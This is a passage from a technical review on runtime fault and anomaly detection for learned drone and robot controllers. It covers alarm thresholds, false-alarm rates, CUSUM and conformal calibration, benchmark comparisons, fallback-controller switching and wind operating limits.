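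Profiles based on elapsed time work in a simulator, where runs follow a similar course, but a real drone may reach its first turn after 20 seconds on one flight and 40 on another. Liu and colleagues also tried profiles based on the fraction of the run completed and on broad stages of the run. The fraction can be calculated during a flight only if the flight's length is known in advance, so separate profiles for take-off, hover, cruise and landing are probably more practical for a drone.

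ACTI then smooths z by averaging its last 20 values, which would cut random variation by a factor of about 4.5 if the values were independent. Smoothing also slows detection, because a sudden change takes time to fill the 20-value window. At a medium fault severity, it increased the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps but separated faulty scores from clean ones much better. Finally, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the smoothed clean scores.

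### How many false alarms a percentile gives

A threshold at the 95th percentile is far too low for a drone in service. By definition, 5% of clean scores exceed it. If the detector checks 30 times a second and the scores are independent, it raises 1.5 false alarms a second.

The detector makes 108,000 checks an hour, so one false alarm an hour requires a threshold at the 99.9991st percentile of clean scores. For normally distributed scores, this raises the threshold from 1.6 to 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. Estimating this percentile directly takes many hours of clean flight, because each hour contains only about one score above it. Extrapolating from a normal curve takes less data, but extreme values are often more common in real scores than the curve predicts.

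Correlation changes the calculation because high scores arrive in clusters. Suppose 5% of scores exceed the threshold and each cluster lasts ten steps on average. Counting each cluster as one alarm gives 540 alarms an hour, or about one every seven seconds. To get one an hour, the threshold must be at about the 99.991st percentile, assuming clusters above that threshold also average ten steps. Correlation therefore makes the required percentile less extreme, but leaves fewer independent samples for estimating it.

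Requiring several high scores in a row reduces false alarms much less when scores are correlated. With the 95th-percentile threshold and independent scores, a rule that requires four in a row produces 0.6 false alarms an hour. If each high score has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so that high scores come in runs of ten on average, the same rule produces 394 an hour.

### Cumulative-sum tests

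A steady wind may shift every score slightly without pushing any one of them over a high threshold. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up such small shifts. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the rule as

W = max(0, previous W + log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)])

where x is the new score, f₀ is its distribution in clean conditions and f₁ its distribution after the change. The alarm sounds when W exceeds a limit b. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the change raises their mean from 0 to m, each step adds m × (x − m/2). Scores below m/2 pull the sum back towards zero, and scores above it push the sum up.

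If the scores are independent, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b checks. At 30 checks a second, an hour is 108,000 checks, so setting b = log(108,000), or about 11.6, makes that average at least an hour. The average detection delay is then roughly 2b/m² checks. The table compares this delay with that of a threshold on single scores that also gives one false alarm an hour.

| Shift in the mean score | CUSUM tuned to that shift | Threshold on single scores |
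|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 3.1 s | 7 min |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.8 s | 64 s |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.2 s | 3 s |

In the previous section, a push of 2 m/s² shifted the one-step velocity residual by 0.8 standard deviations. At 50 checks a second, a CUSUM would detect the push in about 0.8 seconds, compared with two minutes if each score were tested separately. Monitoring both directions on two horizontal axes takes four sums, which creates more chances of a false alarm. Raising the threshold b by log 4 to compensate adds less than 0.1 seconds to the detection delay.

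These delays depend on an accurate f₀. If the mean score on a healthy flight is slightly above m/2, W climbs until the alarm sounds. Khushiyant (2026), in *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection*, tested a CUSUM on 18 real flights of a six-rotor drone, 12 of them with a damaged propeller blade. The CUSUM detected the damage on all 12 but also raised an alarm on all six healthy flights. The average delay was 15.8 windows of data, which Khushiyant equates to 21 seconds. Because each 1.3-second window overlaps the previous one by half, the delay seems closer to 11 seconds.

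Khushiyant also compared each window with models of healthy and damaged flight, smoothed the result, and declared a fault if more than half of a flight's windows indicated one. This method caught all 12 damaged flights and wrongly flagged one of the six healthy ones. Six healthy flights are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since one error is compatible with a true rate of up to 58%. The vote needs the whole flight, so it suits a maintenance check after landing better than an alarm in the air.

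### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold by rank, without assuming any shape for the distribution of scores. The engineer sorts n clean scores from smallest to largest and takes number k as the threshold, where

k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up

and α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. With 99 scores and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest. The guarantee requires the new score and the n clean ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new clean score then has the same chance of taking any of the n + 1 ranks, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most α.

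If α is less than 1/(n + 1), k is larger than n, so no threshold qualifies. A 10% false-alarm rate therefore needs at least nine scores. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which studies monitors for robot policies, had only five calibration runs on a real robot. For that experiment, it set a 50% target and reported no false-alarm rate.

A 5% guarantee applied to single checks still allows 1.5 false alarms a second. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes a simple alternative, calibrating on the highest score from each clean run. α is then the probability of any false alarm during a run, and n is the number of clean runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) combines this idea with a time-varying threshold by measuring each clean run's largest deviation from the average profile. It leaves out the correction from n to n + 1, so its false-alarm level is only approximate.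 With 20 runs and a 10% target, taking the 18th smallest deviation instead of the 19th raises the expected false-alarm rate from 9.5% to 14.3%.

For ten-minute flights, a false alarm on one flight in six is about one per hour of flight. Five clean flights are enough to guarantee this rate if the threshold is set to the highest of their five scores. But the guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of five flights the engineer might have recorded. For one such set in ten, the threshold is low enough to give false alarms on more than 37% of later flights. With 59 calibration flights, that figure falls to about 23%.

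### Correlated data and changed conditions

Successive scores from one flight are not exchangeable, because each resembles the one before. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, calculate how much of the guarantee survives. Their result covers stationary series, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. If each score depends only on the current data point, the probability of a false alarm on the next check is at most

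α + τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)

for any gap of τ steps, where β(τ) measures the dependence that remains across such a gap. A score that also uses the previous L data points adds roughly L to τ, so smoothing weakens the guarantee further.

If an engineer has 360,000 clean scores (200 minutes at 30 checks a second) and dependence between scores vanishes after two seconds, the correlation adds at most 0.017 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. This hardly matters for a target of 5%, but it is 18 times the one-in-108,000 rate needed for one false alarm an hour. In real weather, dependence can last for a whole flight, so the number of separate flights, preferably on different days, is a better guide to how much data the engineer has than the number of scores.

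A shift in conditions can remove the conformal guarantee. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the environment or the operator's behaviour as reasons it may not hold in deployment. Even a small shift can have a large effect. If normally distributed scores give one false alarm an hour, and worn propellers raise their mean by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to about eight an hour, while a shift of one standard deviation raises it to 56.

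Retraining the policy also causes a shift because it changes the closed-loop system. The guarantee in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) assumes that calibration and test runs come from the same system, so a new policy needs a new threshold. Pan and colleagues' drone receives a new policy every five seconds, so there is no fixed system to calibrate on.

One remedy is to update the threshold in service. In *An Edge-Computing Reference Architecture for Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), bridge monitors update their thresholds on a schedule, because temperature, traffic and wind change a bridge's vibrations without damaging it. However, updating can also raise the threshold to accommodate a fault. In simulated robot tasks, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* found that updating after every run reduced false alarms to 0.5% of successful runs but caught only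 29% of failures. Updating only after successful runs caught 94% of failures, with false alarms on 8% of successful runs. Even then, false alarms reached 19% to 37% under compound drift. A drone should make such updates between flights, because whether a flight has succeeded isn't known until it ends.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, avoid calibration data with a test that remains valid however often it runs. It uses a barrier function B, a learned measure of danger that should not rise on average while the system behaves as its safety certificate assumes. The evidence M starts at 1, and after each step the monitor calculates

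new M = M × (1 + λ × increase in B)

where λ depends only on earlier data and is small enough to keep M from going negative. If the certificate's assumption holds, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α during a run is at most α, and the steps need not be independent. For α = 5%, the alarm sounds at M = 20. If M grows by 10% a step, that takes 32 steps. The alarm means that the data contradict the certificate, which is not the same as predicting a crash. A drone also needs a suitable barrier function before an engineer can use this test.

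### Comparing scores at the same moment

Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen score from a faulty period is higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The result depends on which clean scores the researcher uses. Researchers commonly take them from the same run, before the fault began, but if scores rise during every run, faulty or not, this raises the AUROC even when the detector doesn't respond to the fault.

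In *OOD-RL-Bench* (July 2026), Mittag and colleagues used a matched-time comparison instead. They ran LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, for up to 500 steps and introduced a fault a third of the way through. For each faulty run, they recorded a fault-free run with the same random seed and compared the two runs' detector scores at the same steps. Under this comparison, the AUROC of the detector based on Lyapunov divergence, a measure of how fast similar trajectories separate, fell from 0.90 to 0.54 because the detector had mostly been responding to elapsed time.

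The later ACTI study checked for this problem by labelling the last two-thirds of clean runs as faulty. Eight of its fifteen detectors, including ACTI, flagged these nonexistent faults when those steps were compared with earlier ones.

The same mistake is easy to make with a real drone. Suppose an engineer switches on a fan two minutes into every test flight. The residual could grow with or without the fan, because a given motor command may produce less thrust as the battery drains. The engineer can check for this by flying the same route for the same time with the fan off and comparing the residuals.

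*OOD-RL-Bench* tested eight detectors on nine faults, with one policy and 20 faulty runs per fault. PEDM, the detector from the previous section that scores the closest of many predictions from an ensemble, had the best average AUROC, at 0.874. A detector based on statistics of recent observations, such as their means and spreads, came second at 0.839. The CUSUM scored 0.495, no better than guessing, and was not the best even on gradual changes, which such tests are designed to detect.

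PEDM ranked high but raised alarms late. It took 272 steps on average, counting runs with no alarm as the full 334 steps remaining. Its threshold was the highest score in the clean validation data, and many faulty scores did not reach it. When the researchers multiplied every change in the spacecraft's state by a constant factor, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 but took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while the recent-statistics detector had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 steps.

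### Fifteen detectors in six environments

The November 2026 ACTI study extended the comparison to fifteen detectors in six simulated environments: LunarLander, a two-link pendulum, three walking or running robots, and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies for each environment and repeated the procedure for every policy. They chose the fault severities before looking at any detector's results.

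ACTI compares a forward model, which is an ordinary dynamics model, with a reverse model that predicts the step back from the next state and the command. The raw score is the difference between the log-likelihoods that the two models assign to the observed transition. The table shows results for some of the leading detectors and, for contrast, the Mahalanobis distance, averaged over the faults that the researchers could test in all six environments.

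| Detector | AUROC | Clean steps flagged when 95% of faulty steps are flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 13% | 11.1 steps |
| ACTI without commands | 0.949 | 15% | 17.5 steps |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22% | 12.5 steps |
| Plain forward prediction error | 0.911 | 24% | 11.8 steps |
| Recent statistics | 0.898 | 22% | 38.9 steps |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 39% | 53.1 steps |

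The reverse model added no measurable benefit. A version with only the forward model, but the same profile and smoothing, had an AUROC not significantly different from ACTI's and raised alarms 2.2 steps earlier. Mittag and colleagues recommend it over their more elaborate method. Smoothing alone improved ACTI's AUROC by 0.040 at medium severity, about the same as ACTI's overall lead of 0.041 over PEDM. PEDM's score is a single-step error, so smoothing it might close much of the gap.

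The matched-time comparison also reduced the apparent value of giving the models the command. The command seemed to add 0.09 to the AUROC in a pilot with one policy and no matching, but it added 0.010 in the full study.

### What the rankings show about wind

We can infer little about wind from the headline ranking, which covers four faults. Three were made by editing recorded observations to add noise, remove readings, or suddenly shift the values, so the policy never reacted to them. Only the fourth, a stuck actuator, acted on the live system.

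Faults that change the dynamics are more like wind, but Mittag and colleagues could set suitable severities for them in only three environments. One of the two faults multiplies every change in state by a constant factor from onset, and the other increases that factor gradually. The table gives the AUROC for each, with the constant-factor fault first.

| Detector | LunarLander | Two-link pendulum | Breakout |
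|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI without commands | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| PEDM | 0.79 / 0.73 | 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.73 / 0.67 |
| Plain forward prediction error | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| Recent statistics | 0.72 / 0.66 | 0.62 / 0.58 | 0.92 / 0.85 |

With the constant factor, the full ACTI detector scored 0.81 on LunarLander and 0.96 on the pendulum. The other detectors' ranking varied by environment. The recent-statistics detector scored best on Breakout but did poorly on the pendulum, so a detector's average score across environments is a weak guide to whether it suits a particular drone.

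Even these faults differ from wind. Doubling a hovering drone's changes of state has almost no effect because those changes are close to zero, whereas wind pushes the drone whether or not it is moving. An engineer who needs to detect wind should therefore test the detector with wind.

### When combining scores makes detection worse

An alarm based on the highest of several scores can perform worse than one based on a single score. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) tested this on recordings of a round pusher moving a block, comparing 700 unaltered short sequences with 5,250 in which either the positions or the commands had been altered. Plain transition error, the largest difference between a recorded next position and the predicted one, had an AUROC of 0.982. The maximum of three scores, which covered unusual movement, unusual commands and a scaled transition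 error, had an AUROC of 0.957.

The maximum can be a worse alarm score because a harmless but abrupt movement raises it as much as a real inconsistency does. One suggestion is to choose the alarm score by its performance on the intended task and record the others for diagnosis.

The test favoured transition error because it changed either the positions or the commands, but not both, which creates the mismatch that transition error measures. For the alarm threshold, Or used the 571st-lowest of 600 clean scores, the same rank that conformal calibration would give for a 5% target. But some of the 600 sequences may come from the same recording, so the conformal guarantee does not apply, and Or did not measure the false-alarm rate on new data.

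### Measuring false alarms and delay

Once the threshold is fixed, the engineer runs the detector on clean flights not used for fitting or calibration and counts separate alarms per hour. If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate, T hours without one give a 95% upper limit of 3/T per hour. Three hours without a false alarm therefore support a claim of at most one per hour, and 30 hours without one support a claim of at most one per ten hours. An engineer who changes the threshold after seeing these flights needs new flights for the final test.

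The delay must be measured at the same threshold as the false-alarm rate. ACTI's average delay of 11.1 steps came with alarms on 5% of clean steps, and a threshold suitable for service would take longer to cross. Chance can also produce short delays. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would take about 20 steps on average to "detect" a fault. Timing the first alarm in the matched clean flight, starting from the moment the fault began in the faulty flight, shows how much of the apparent speed is due to chance.

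Researchers should count missed faults separately from detection delays. Suppose a detector catches nine faults after ten steps each and misses a tenth. If the researcher records the miss as a delay lasting until the end of the run, the average delay is 42 steps when 334 steps remain after the fault and 109 when 1,000 remain, although the detector performed identically. A more useful measure is the share of faults detected within the time the drone has to respond, reported separately for each wind speed.

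## Deciding what the system does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the response suits the danger and takes effect in time. According to Hodge and colleagues' October 2025 survey of detection for safety assurance, the system can switch to a fallback with lower performance or ask a human operator to step in, and its developers can later retrain the model and the detector. Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to plan for these responses when first specifying the system, because handovers and alerts affect its whole design.

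Unfamiliar conditions are often harmless, so the system should try milder responses first. An example in the survey is a ground robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, which should work just as well under a black one. If the robot stopped every time a change like this set off an alarm, it would be too slow to be useful, and its operators would stop trusting the alarms.

| Response | When it suits | Drawback |
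|---|---|---|
| Record the data and continue | The residual is unusual, but lean and tracking error are normal | Does nothing for the current flight |
| Slow down | The drone is near obstacles or flying fast into the wind | Can increase drag when flying downwind |
| Keep farther from obstacles | Tracking error is growing slowly | May leave no way through a narrow space |
| Hand over to a fallback controller | The disturbance is about to exceed what the policy can handle | The fallback may do worse in the same wind |
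| Land or stop | The fallback is close to its own limits | Needs a clear place and enough control to reach it |

Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, but its effect on drag depends on the direction of flight. If Tasim and Sun's drone is flying upwind at 8 m/s in a 12 m/s wind, stopping reduces the lean it needs from about 20 degrees to 7.5. If it is flying downwind at that speed, stopping triples the relative wind and increases the drag ninefold.

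A score that detects unfamiliar conditions well can be a poor guide to how severe the response should be. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tested this on a simulated power grid. The learned controller hands over to a conventional optimizer when several networks that predict its future reward disagree too much. This disagreement and four standard novelty scores were about equally good at recognizing unfamiliar conditions, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. But the disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the loss of reward, compared with −0.22 to −0.16 for the novelty scores. Zhang also sets the switching threshold using states in which the learned controller did much worse than a reference controller, rather than clean data alone.

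### A checked controller behind a learned one

Engineers often build the switch as a Simplex architecture. It combines a high-performance controller that they do not fully trust, a simple controller that they can check, and a monitor that chooses between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller does not have to do everything the other one does. A delivery drone's fallback might only have to hover and land.

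Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a rod that a motorized arm must balance upright. A small neural network normally balances the rod, with a linear feedback controller as the fallback. Every 2 ms, the monitor calculates

index = xᵀPx

where x contains the two angles and their rates of change. The researchers chose the matrix P so that the fallback should be able to recover from any state with an index below 1. These states make up its estimated recoverable region. When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the fallback. In one test, someone pushed the rod, the network began to lose control, and the fallback brought the rod back upright.

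The monitor and the fallback run in an isolated part of the computer, so a software crash or an intrusion on the network's side should not disable them. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. The controller needs a command every 4 ms, and the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips to the network took 3.98 ms.

The recoverable region depends on a model of the rod. Nesti and colleagues varied the model's parameters by 5% and found no state on the region's edge from which the fallback failed. This test did not cover a lasting outside force. A bad command could carry the rod out of the region between two checks, so the monitor should ideally test the predicted next state. They left out this prediction step because computing time was limited and the estimated region was much smaller than the true one.

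In their second system, a wheeled rover, the monitor limits the speed to 1.5 m/s as an obstacle gets closer, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 ms. The monitor and the fallback use only a laser scanner, so a misleading camera image can affect only the learned controller. In the two-metre-wide corridor, the researchers had to keep the side zones small to avoid many false stops.

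*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) groups switching rules into formulas worked out in advance, proofs calculated during operation, and fixed sets of states. All three are limited by how well the engineer can describe the states from which the fallback can recover.

### Handing control back

If the monitor returned control to the network as soon as the index fell below 1, sensor noise could make it switch back and forth rapidly. Switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Nesti and colleagues therefore return control only when the index falls below 0.1. Engineers call this gap between the thresholds hysteresis. Because the index is quadratic, a value of 0.1 means the state is about 32% of the way from the balance point to the edge of the region.

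Hysteresis that depends only on the state can fail in a steady wind. In the earlier system, next x = 1.1x + u + d, the policy was trained on x between −1 and 1. Suppose that d is 0.6 and the alarm sounds when x exceeds 1. A fallback with an integral term and enough control authority brings x back to zero, and the monitor returns control to the policy because the state looks ordinary. With d still at 0.6, the alarm sounds again after three steps. Widening the gap between the alarm and return thresholds cannot prevent this cycle, because the fallback brings x all the way to zero.

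The monitor should therefore also check the disturbance before handing back control. This policy can hold against any d below 0.5, so the monitor might wait until the estimated disturbance has stayed below 0.4 for a set time. After a serious alarm, a person can decide when to hand back control. On the rover, an operator must acknowledge a full stop before the network can drive again.

Each controller also needs suitable starting values. If a PID fallback starts with its integral term at zero, the drone drifts until the term has built up. Starting the term from the latest force estimate avoids much of this drift. A learned estimator that uses several seconds of history should keep running while the fallback is in control, so that its inputs are current when the policy takes over again.

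### How late an alarm can come

Smoothing the score can use up most of the time available. Averaging 20 samples at 30 Hz takes 0.67 s. If nothing opposes the wind during that time, a drone that starts at rest with constant acceleration a moves a distance of ½at². The 27 g drone in Huang's 8 m/s wind, accelerating at 8 m/s², would move about 1.8 m and reach 5.3 m/s. The racing drone, accelerating at 0.5 m/s², would move about 0.1 m and reach 0.3 m/s.

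The fallback must then stop the drone before it hits anything. Let D be the distance to an obstacle downwind, A the largest horizontal acceleration that the fallback can produce, and t the time from the start of the wind until the fallback takes full effect. The drone drifts ½at² in that time. The fallback then slows it at A − a, which takes another (at)²/(2(A − a)) of distance. Setting the total equal to D gives

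t = √(2D(A − a)/(aA))

To be useful, an alarm must come before t by at least the time needed to switch controllers and tilt the drone. The table is based on an assumed delay of 0.2 s and a maximum lean of 45 degrees, and that lean gives A = 9.8 m/s².

| Distance to obstacle | Latest alarm if the wind accelerates the drone at 8 m/s² | Latest alarm at 0.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.01 s | 1.7 s |
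| 2 m | 0.10 s | 2.6 s |
| 5 m | 0.28 s | 4.2 s |

A 20-sample average is fast enough for the heavier drone at all three distances but too slow for the lighter one at any distance. An operator who needs two seconds to react could help only the heavier drone, and only at the two longer distances.

The formula overestimates the clear space the light drone needs, because the push weakens as the drone starts to move with the wind. With 0.67 s for averaging and 0.2 s for the handover, it gives 16 m. If the drag falls in proportion to the relative wind, as in Huang's simulator, the drone needs about 4.6 m, so the alarm would come just in time for an obstacle 5 m away but too late for one 2 m away. A drone already flying towards the obstacle has less time, because at 4 m/s it covers another 3.5 m before the fallback takes effect.

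The time budget should use the detector's longest running time, not its average. Hodge and colleagues found that very few studies report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case.

### Switching in a particle accelerator

Saxena and Scheinker also designed a way to switch controllers in the simulated accelerator where they displaced a magnet. The learned policy sets the 22 magnets while the beam looks familiar. When the squared Mahalanobis distance of the compressed beam shape exceeds a threshold, extremum seeking takes over. This method makes small changes to the settings, measures their effect on beam quality, and moves towards settings that improve it.

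Extremum seeking needs no model of the accelerator, so it still works when a magnet is displaced. But with 22 settings to adjust, it can be slow or can stop at a mediocre solution. Saxena and Scheinker therefore start the search from the settings the policy recommends. These may be a poor starting point, because the policy chooses them based on the same unfamiliar beam that caused the switch to extremum seeking.

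Their June 2026 results cover the switching signal but not its effect on the beam. They compared 8,192 familiar beam profiles with 128 profiles from the accelerator with the moving magnet, and left tests of the complete controller to future work. A threshold may be hard to choose because the scores may not separate familiar and unfamiliar beams well. The rule has no hysteresis, so scores near the threshold could cause repeated switching.

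### Switching in simulated caves

*Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments* (Ward, Paral and colleagues, 2025) tested switching between a learned controller and a safety controller over complete simulated flights. The learned controller draws 1,024 command sequences from a distribution that a neural network produces. It simulates each sequence, averages them with more weight on the better ones, and carries out the first command of the average. The safety controller plans a collision-free path to the goal and follows it.

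The switch uses a normalizing flow, a network that converts data into a simple distribution through reversible steps. The flow can then calculate how probable a new input is under the training data. Another network compresses the shape of the drone's surroundings, and the flow calculates the probability of the result. If that probability is too low, the safety controller takes over.

Ward and colleagues trained and tuned the controllers in one small and one large environment, then tested them in those two environments and in a new one of each size. Every controller flew between the same 100 pairs of start and goal points. The table gives the success rate and the average time of successful flights. The controller in the last row uses the learned controller's sampling method, but with an ordinary normal distribution instead of the learned one.

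| Controller | Small, familiar | Small, new | Large, familiar | Large, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 100%, 40 s | 94%, 60 s | 93%, 145 s | 86%, 133 s |
| Learned | 100%, 36 s | 71%, 28 s | 88%, 43 s | 76%, 38 s |
| Combined | 99%, 39 s | 92%, 51 s | 92%, 46 s | 84%, 51 s |
| Sampling without learning | 98%, 35 s | 93%, 37 s | 90%, 46 s | 78%, 41 s |

Switching helped most in the small new environment, where it raised the learned controller's success rate from 71% to 92%. In the large new environment, the rate rose from 76% to 84%, but this could be due to chance. The combined controller was also much faster than the safety controller in both large environments.

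The last row weakens the case for this design. In the small new environment, sampling without learning succeeded about as often as the combined controller and finished 14 seconds sooner. An engineer should therefore compare a switching system with a simpler single controller as well as with its two parts.

The combined controller succeeded less often than the safety controller in all four environments, but only by one or two flights in 100, so the differences may be due to chance. Ward and colleagues suggest that the detector may misclassify some situations, or that the safety controller may fail more often when it takes over close to an obstacle or in a difficult state.

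The simulator models still air, so these flights do not test the switch in wind. The score mainly measures how unusual the cave's shape is, so a strong draught in a familiar tunnel might not trigger the switch.

### Why a fallback can fail

A fallback designed for other conditions may fail when the system needs it. In Huang's tests, a PID controller with gains from another drone crashed in every windy episode. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) simulated a safety scheme that relied on a fallback but ignored the disturbance, and the system broke its safety limit. A version that estimated the disturbance stayed within the limit.

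The same work includes a fallback that levels a simulated quadrotor and applies full thrust to keep it from hitting the ground. A level drone drifts in wind, so this fallback protects its height but not its position. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives conditions under which a quadrotor's fallback provably keeps it in a safe set whenever its unknown parameters are within stated bounds. The proof helps only if those bounds include the conditions that caused the alarm.

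A cautious fallback may also use less of the drone's control authority. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) calculates an enlarged recoverable region for a simulated quadcopter, in an example that limits its tilt to 15 degrees. Tasim and Sun's drone could withstand a 20 m/s wind by leaning about 20 degrees, so a fallback limited to 15 degrees would let it drift.

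The fallback can also take over too late. In the one-line system with a largest command of 0.6, a disturbance of 0.4 shrinks the recoverable range from x below 6 to x below 2. If the monitor uses the range calculated for calm air and switches to the fallback at x = 5, even the largest command gives next x = 5.5 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 5.3, so x keeps growing. The engineer has to include the disturbance when calculating the recoverable range.

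### Whether there is a safe way to stop

A broader objection is that physical systems often cannot halt safely. Software can usually pause an action until a person reviews it, but a drone that cuts its motors at 30 m hits the ground about 2.5 seconds later at roughly 24 m/s. Landing from that height at 2 m/s takes 15 seconds, and a controller must resist the wind throughout. A robot that freezes while holding a hot pan near someone may also cause harm. The safe action depends on the situation, and there may be no time to ask anyone.

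Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, offer a reply to this objection. Before operation, the engineer calculates a region around a safe path from which a recovery controller provably returns to that path. The path can lead around an obstacle or to a landing site, so recovery does not require an immediate stop. Let L be the distance from the path, on a scale that combines position, speed and attitude. Under the recovery controller,

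rate of change of L ≤ −γL + δ

where γ is the rate at which the controller reduces the distance and δ is the fastest rate at which disturbances can increase it. At the edge of the region, L equals its radius r, so the system cannot leave if δ is at most γr. The distance then eventually falls to δ/γ or less.

The main controller needs no such proof. While it runs, a monitor predicts when the system would first leave the region, which gives the latest safe moment to switch. Once the recovery controller takes over, it stays in control, because switching back would require a separate safety condition.

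Berrueta and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor flying past an obstacle of uncertain size. The main controller planned for a radius of 0.30 m, but the real obstacle extended 0.66 to 0.80 m from its centre along each axis. The recovery path cleared the largest possible obstacle. The drone reached its goal safely in all 20 trials, taking 5.2 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 seconds for a method that blends both controllers' commands. In seven trials, it reached the edge of the region before the planned switch and still recovered.

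The gusts in these trials caused accelerations of at most 0.12 m/s², about a quarter of what an 8 m/s wind causes in Huang's racing drone. Some still exceeded the limit in the proof, so the guarantee does not cover those recoveries. Twenty successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The main controller followed a planned path and was not a learned policy, although the theory allows one. On real hardware, the method repeatedly recovered a full-size autonomous racing car from aggressive driving in the rain.

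A precomputed region can provide a safe response where stopping would be dangerous, but only for disturbances within its margin. For a drone, the engineer must compute the region for the strongest wind in which it may fly. Allowing for more wind usually makes the region smaller, so the monitor must switch earlier. If the wind is strong enough, there may be no region from which recovery is certain.

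## Setting operating limits and widening them in service

Some winds are too strong for both the learned controller and its fallback, so the operator needs limits that keep the drone on the ground in such winds or bring it home before they arrive. The limits should cover everything that changes the force on the drone or the force it can produce: the mean wind, gusts, payload, flight speed, battery charge, and distance to surfaces and other aircraft.

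### From test results to a wind limit

An operating limit cannot exceed what the actuators can withstand or the strongest conditions in which the controller has passed its tests. Tasim and Sun's 2.59 kg drone can lean far enough to hold its position in a relative wind of almost 28 m/s, but if its controller had passed tests only up to 20 m/s, the limit would be 20 m/s.

The operator then needs a limit on mean wind speed to compare with a forecast. If the drone has to fly upwind at 8 m/s, a relative wind limit of 20 m/s leaves 12 m/s for the wind, including gusts. Suppose the turbulence intensity is 15% and the operator allows for gusts three standard deviations above the mean. The peak wind is then 1.45 times the mean, so the mean can be at most 8.3 m/s. At a turbulence intensity of 25%, it can be at most 6.9 m/s.

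The limit must also include the height at which it applies. A common rule of thumb is that wind speed increases as the one-seventh power of height. By this rule, a mean wind of 8.3 m/s at 10 m becomes 11.5 m/s at 100 m, which leaves only 0.5 m/s of the 12 m/s for gusts.

### Why a wind limit alone is inadequate

Payload and battery charge affect how much wind a drone can withstand. Suppose Tasim and Sun's drone carries a 1.3 kg box that doubles its drag area, and its battery voltage falls from 4.2 to 3.5 V per cell as it drains. Rotor speed is roughly proportional to voltage, and thrust to the square of rotor speed, so the maximum thrust falls by about 31%. In the table, a tenth of the available thrust is reserved for steering.

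| Load and battery | Strongest relative wind | Strongest wind when flying upwind at 8 m/s | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, full battery | 27.6 m/s | 19.6 m/s | Lean |
| Empty, low battery | 27.6 m/s | 19.6 m/s | Lean |
| With box, full battery | 24.0 m/s | 16.0 m/s | Lean |
| With box, low battery | 15.3 m/s | 7.3 m/s | Thrust |

A limit of 12 m/s would be safe with either the box or a low battery, but not with both, because the drone would then need 96% of its thrust just to hold its height and speed.

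The operator also has to limit how far downwind a drone flies according to its remaining charge, and base the calculation on the strongest wind expected before it gets home. In a 10 m/s wind, a drone that flies at 15 m/s through the air covers 2 km downwind in 80 seconds but needs 400 seconds to return. If the wind rises to 12 m/s before the drone turns back, the return takes 667 seconds.

### Measuring the limits on board

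A hovering drone leans more in stronger wind, so the monitor can use the lean angle as a simple measure of wind and compare it directly with the largest lean in the tests. The thrust command needed to hover rises with a heavier payload or a weaker battery, so it reflects their combined effect on the remaining vertical margin. A downward rangefinder measures height for the ground-effect limit. The monitor needs other sensors or a map to determine distances to walls and other aircraft.

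If the drone uses a learned wind estimate, the wind limit needs a margin for the estimate's error. Tasim and Sun's estimator had an error of about 1.05 m/s over six-second windows. Allowing for twice that error would lower a 12 m/s limit to about 10 m/s. The lean and thrust checks should also stay, because an unfamiliar wind can cause errors in both the estimator and the policy at the same time.

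The operator also needs a stricter limit for take-off than for flight. For example, the drone might take off only if the forecast peak wind speed is below 8 m/s and turn back when the measured peak passes 10 m/s. The gap allows for a poor forecast and for wind that strengthens on the way home.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

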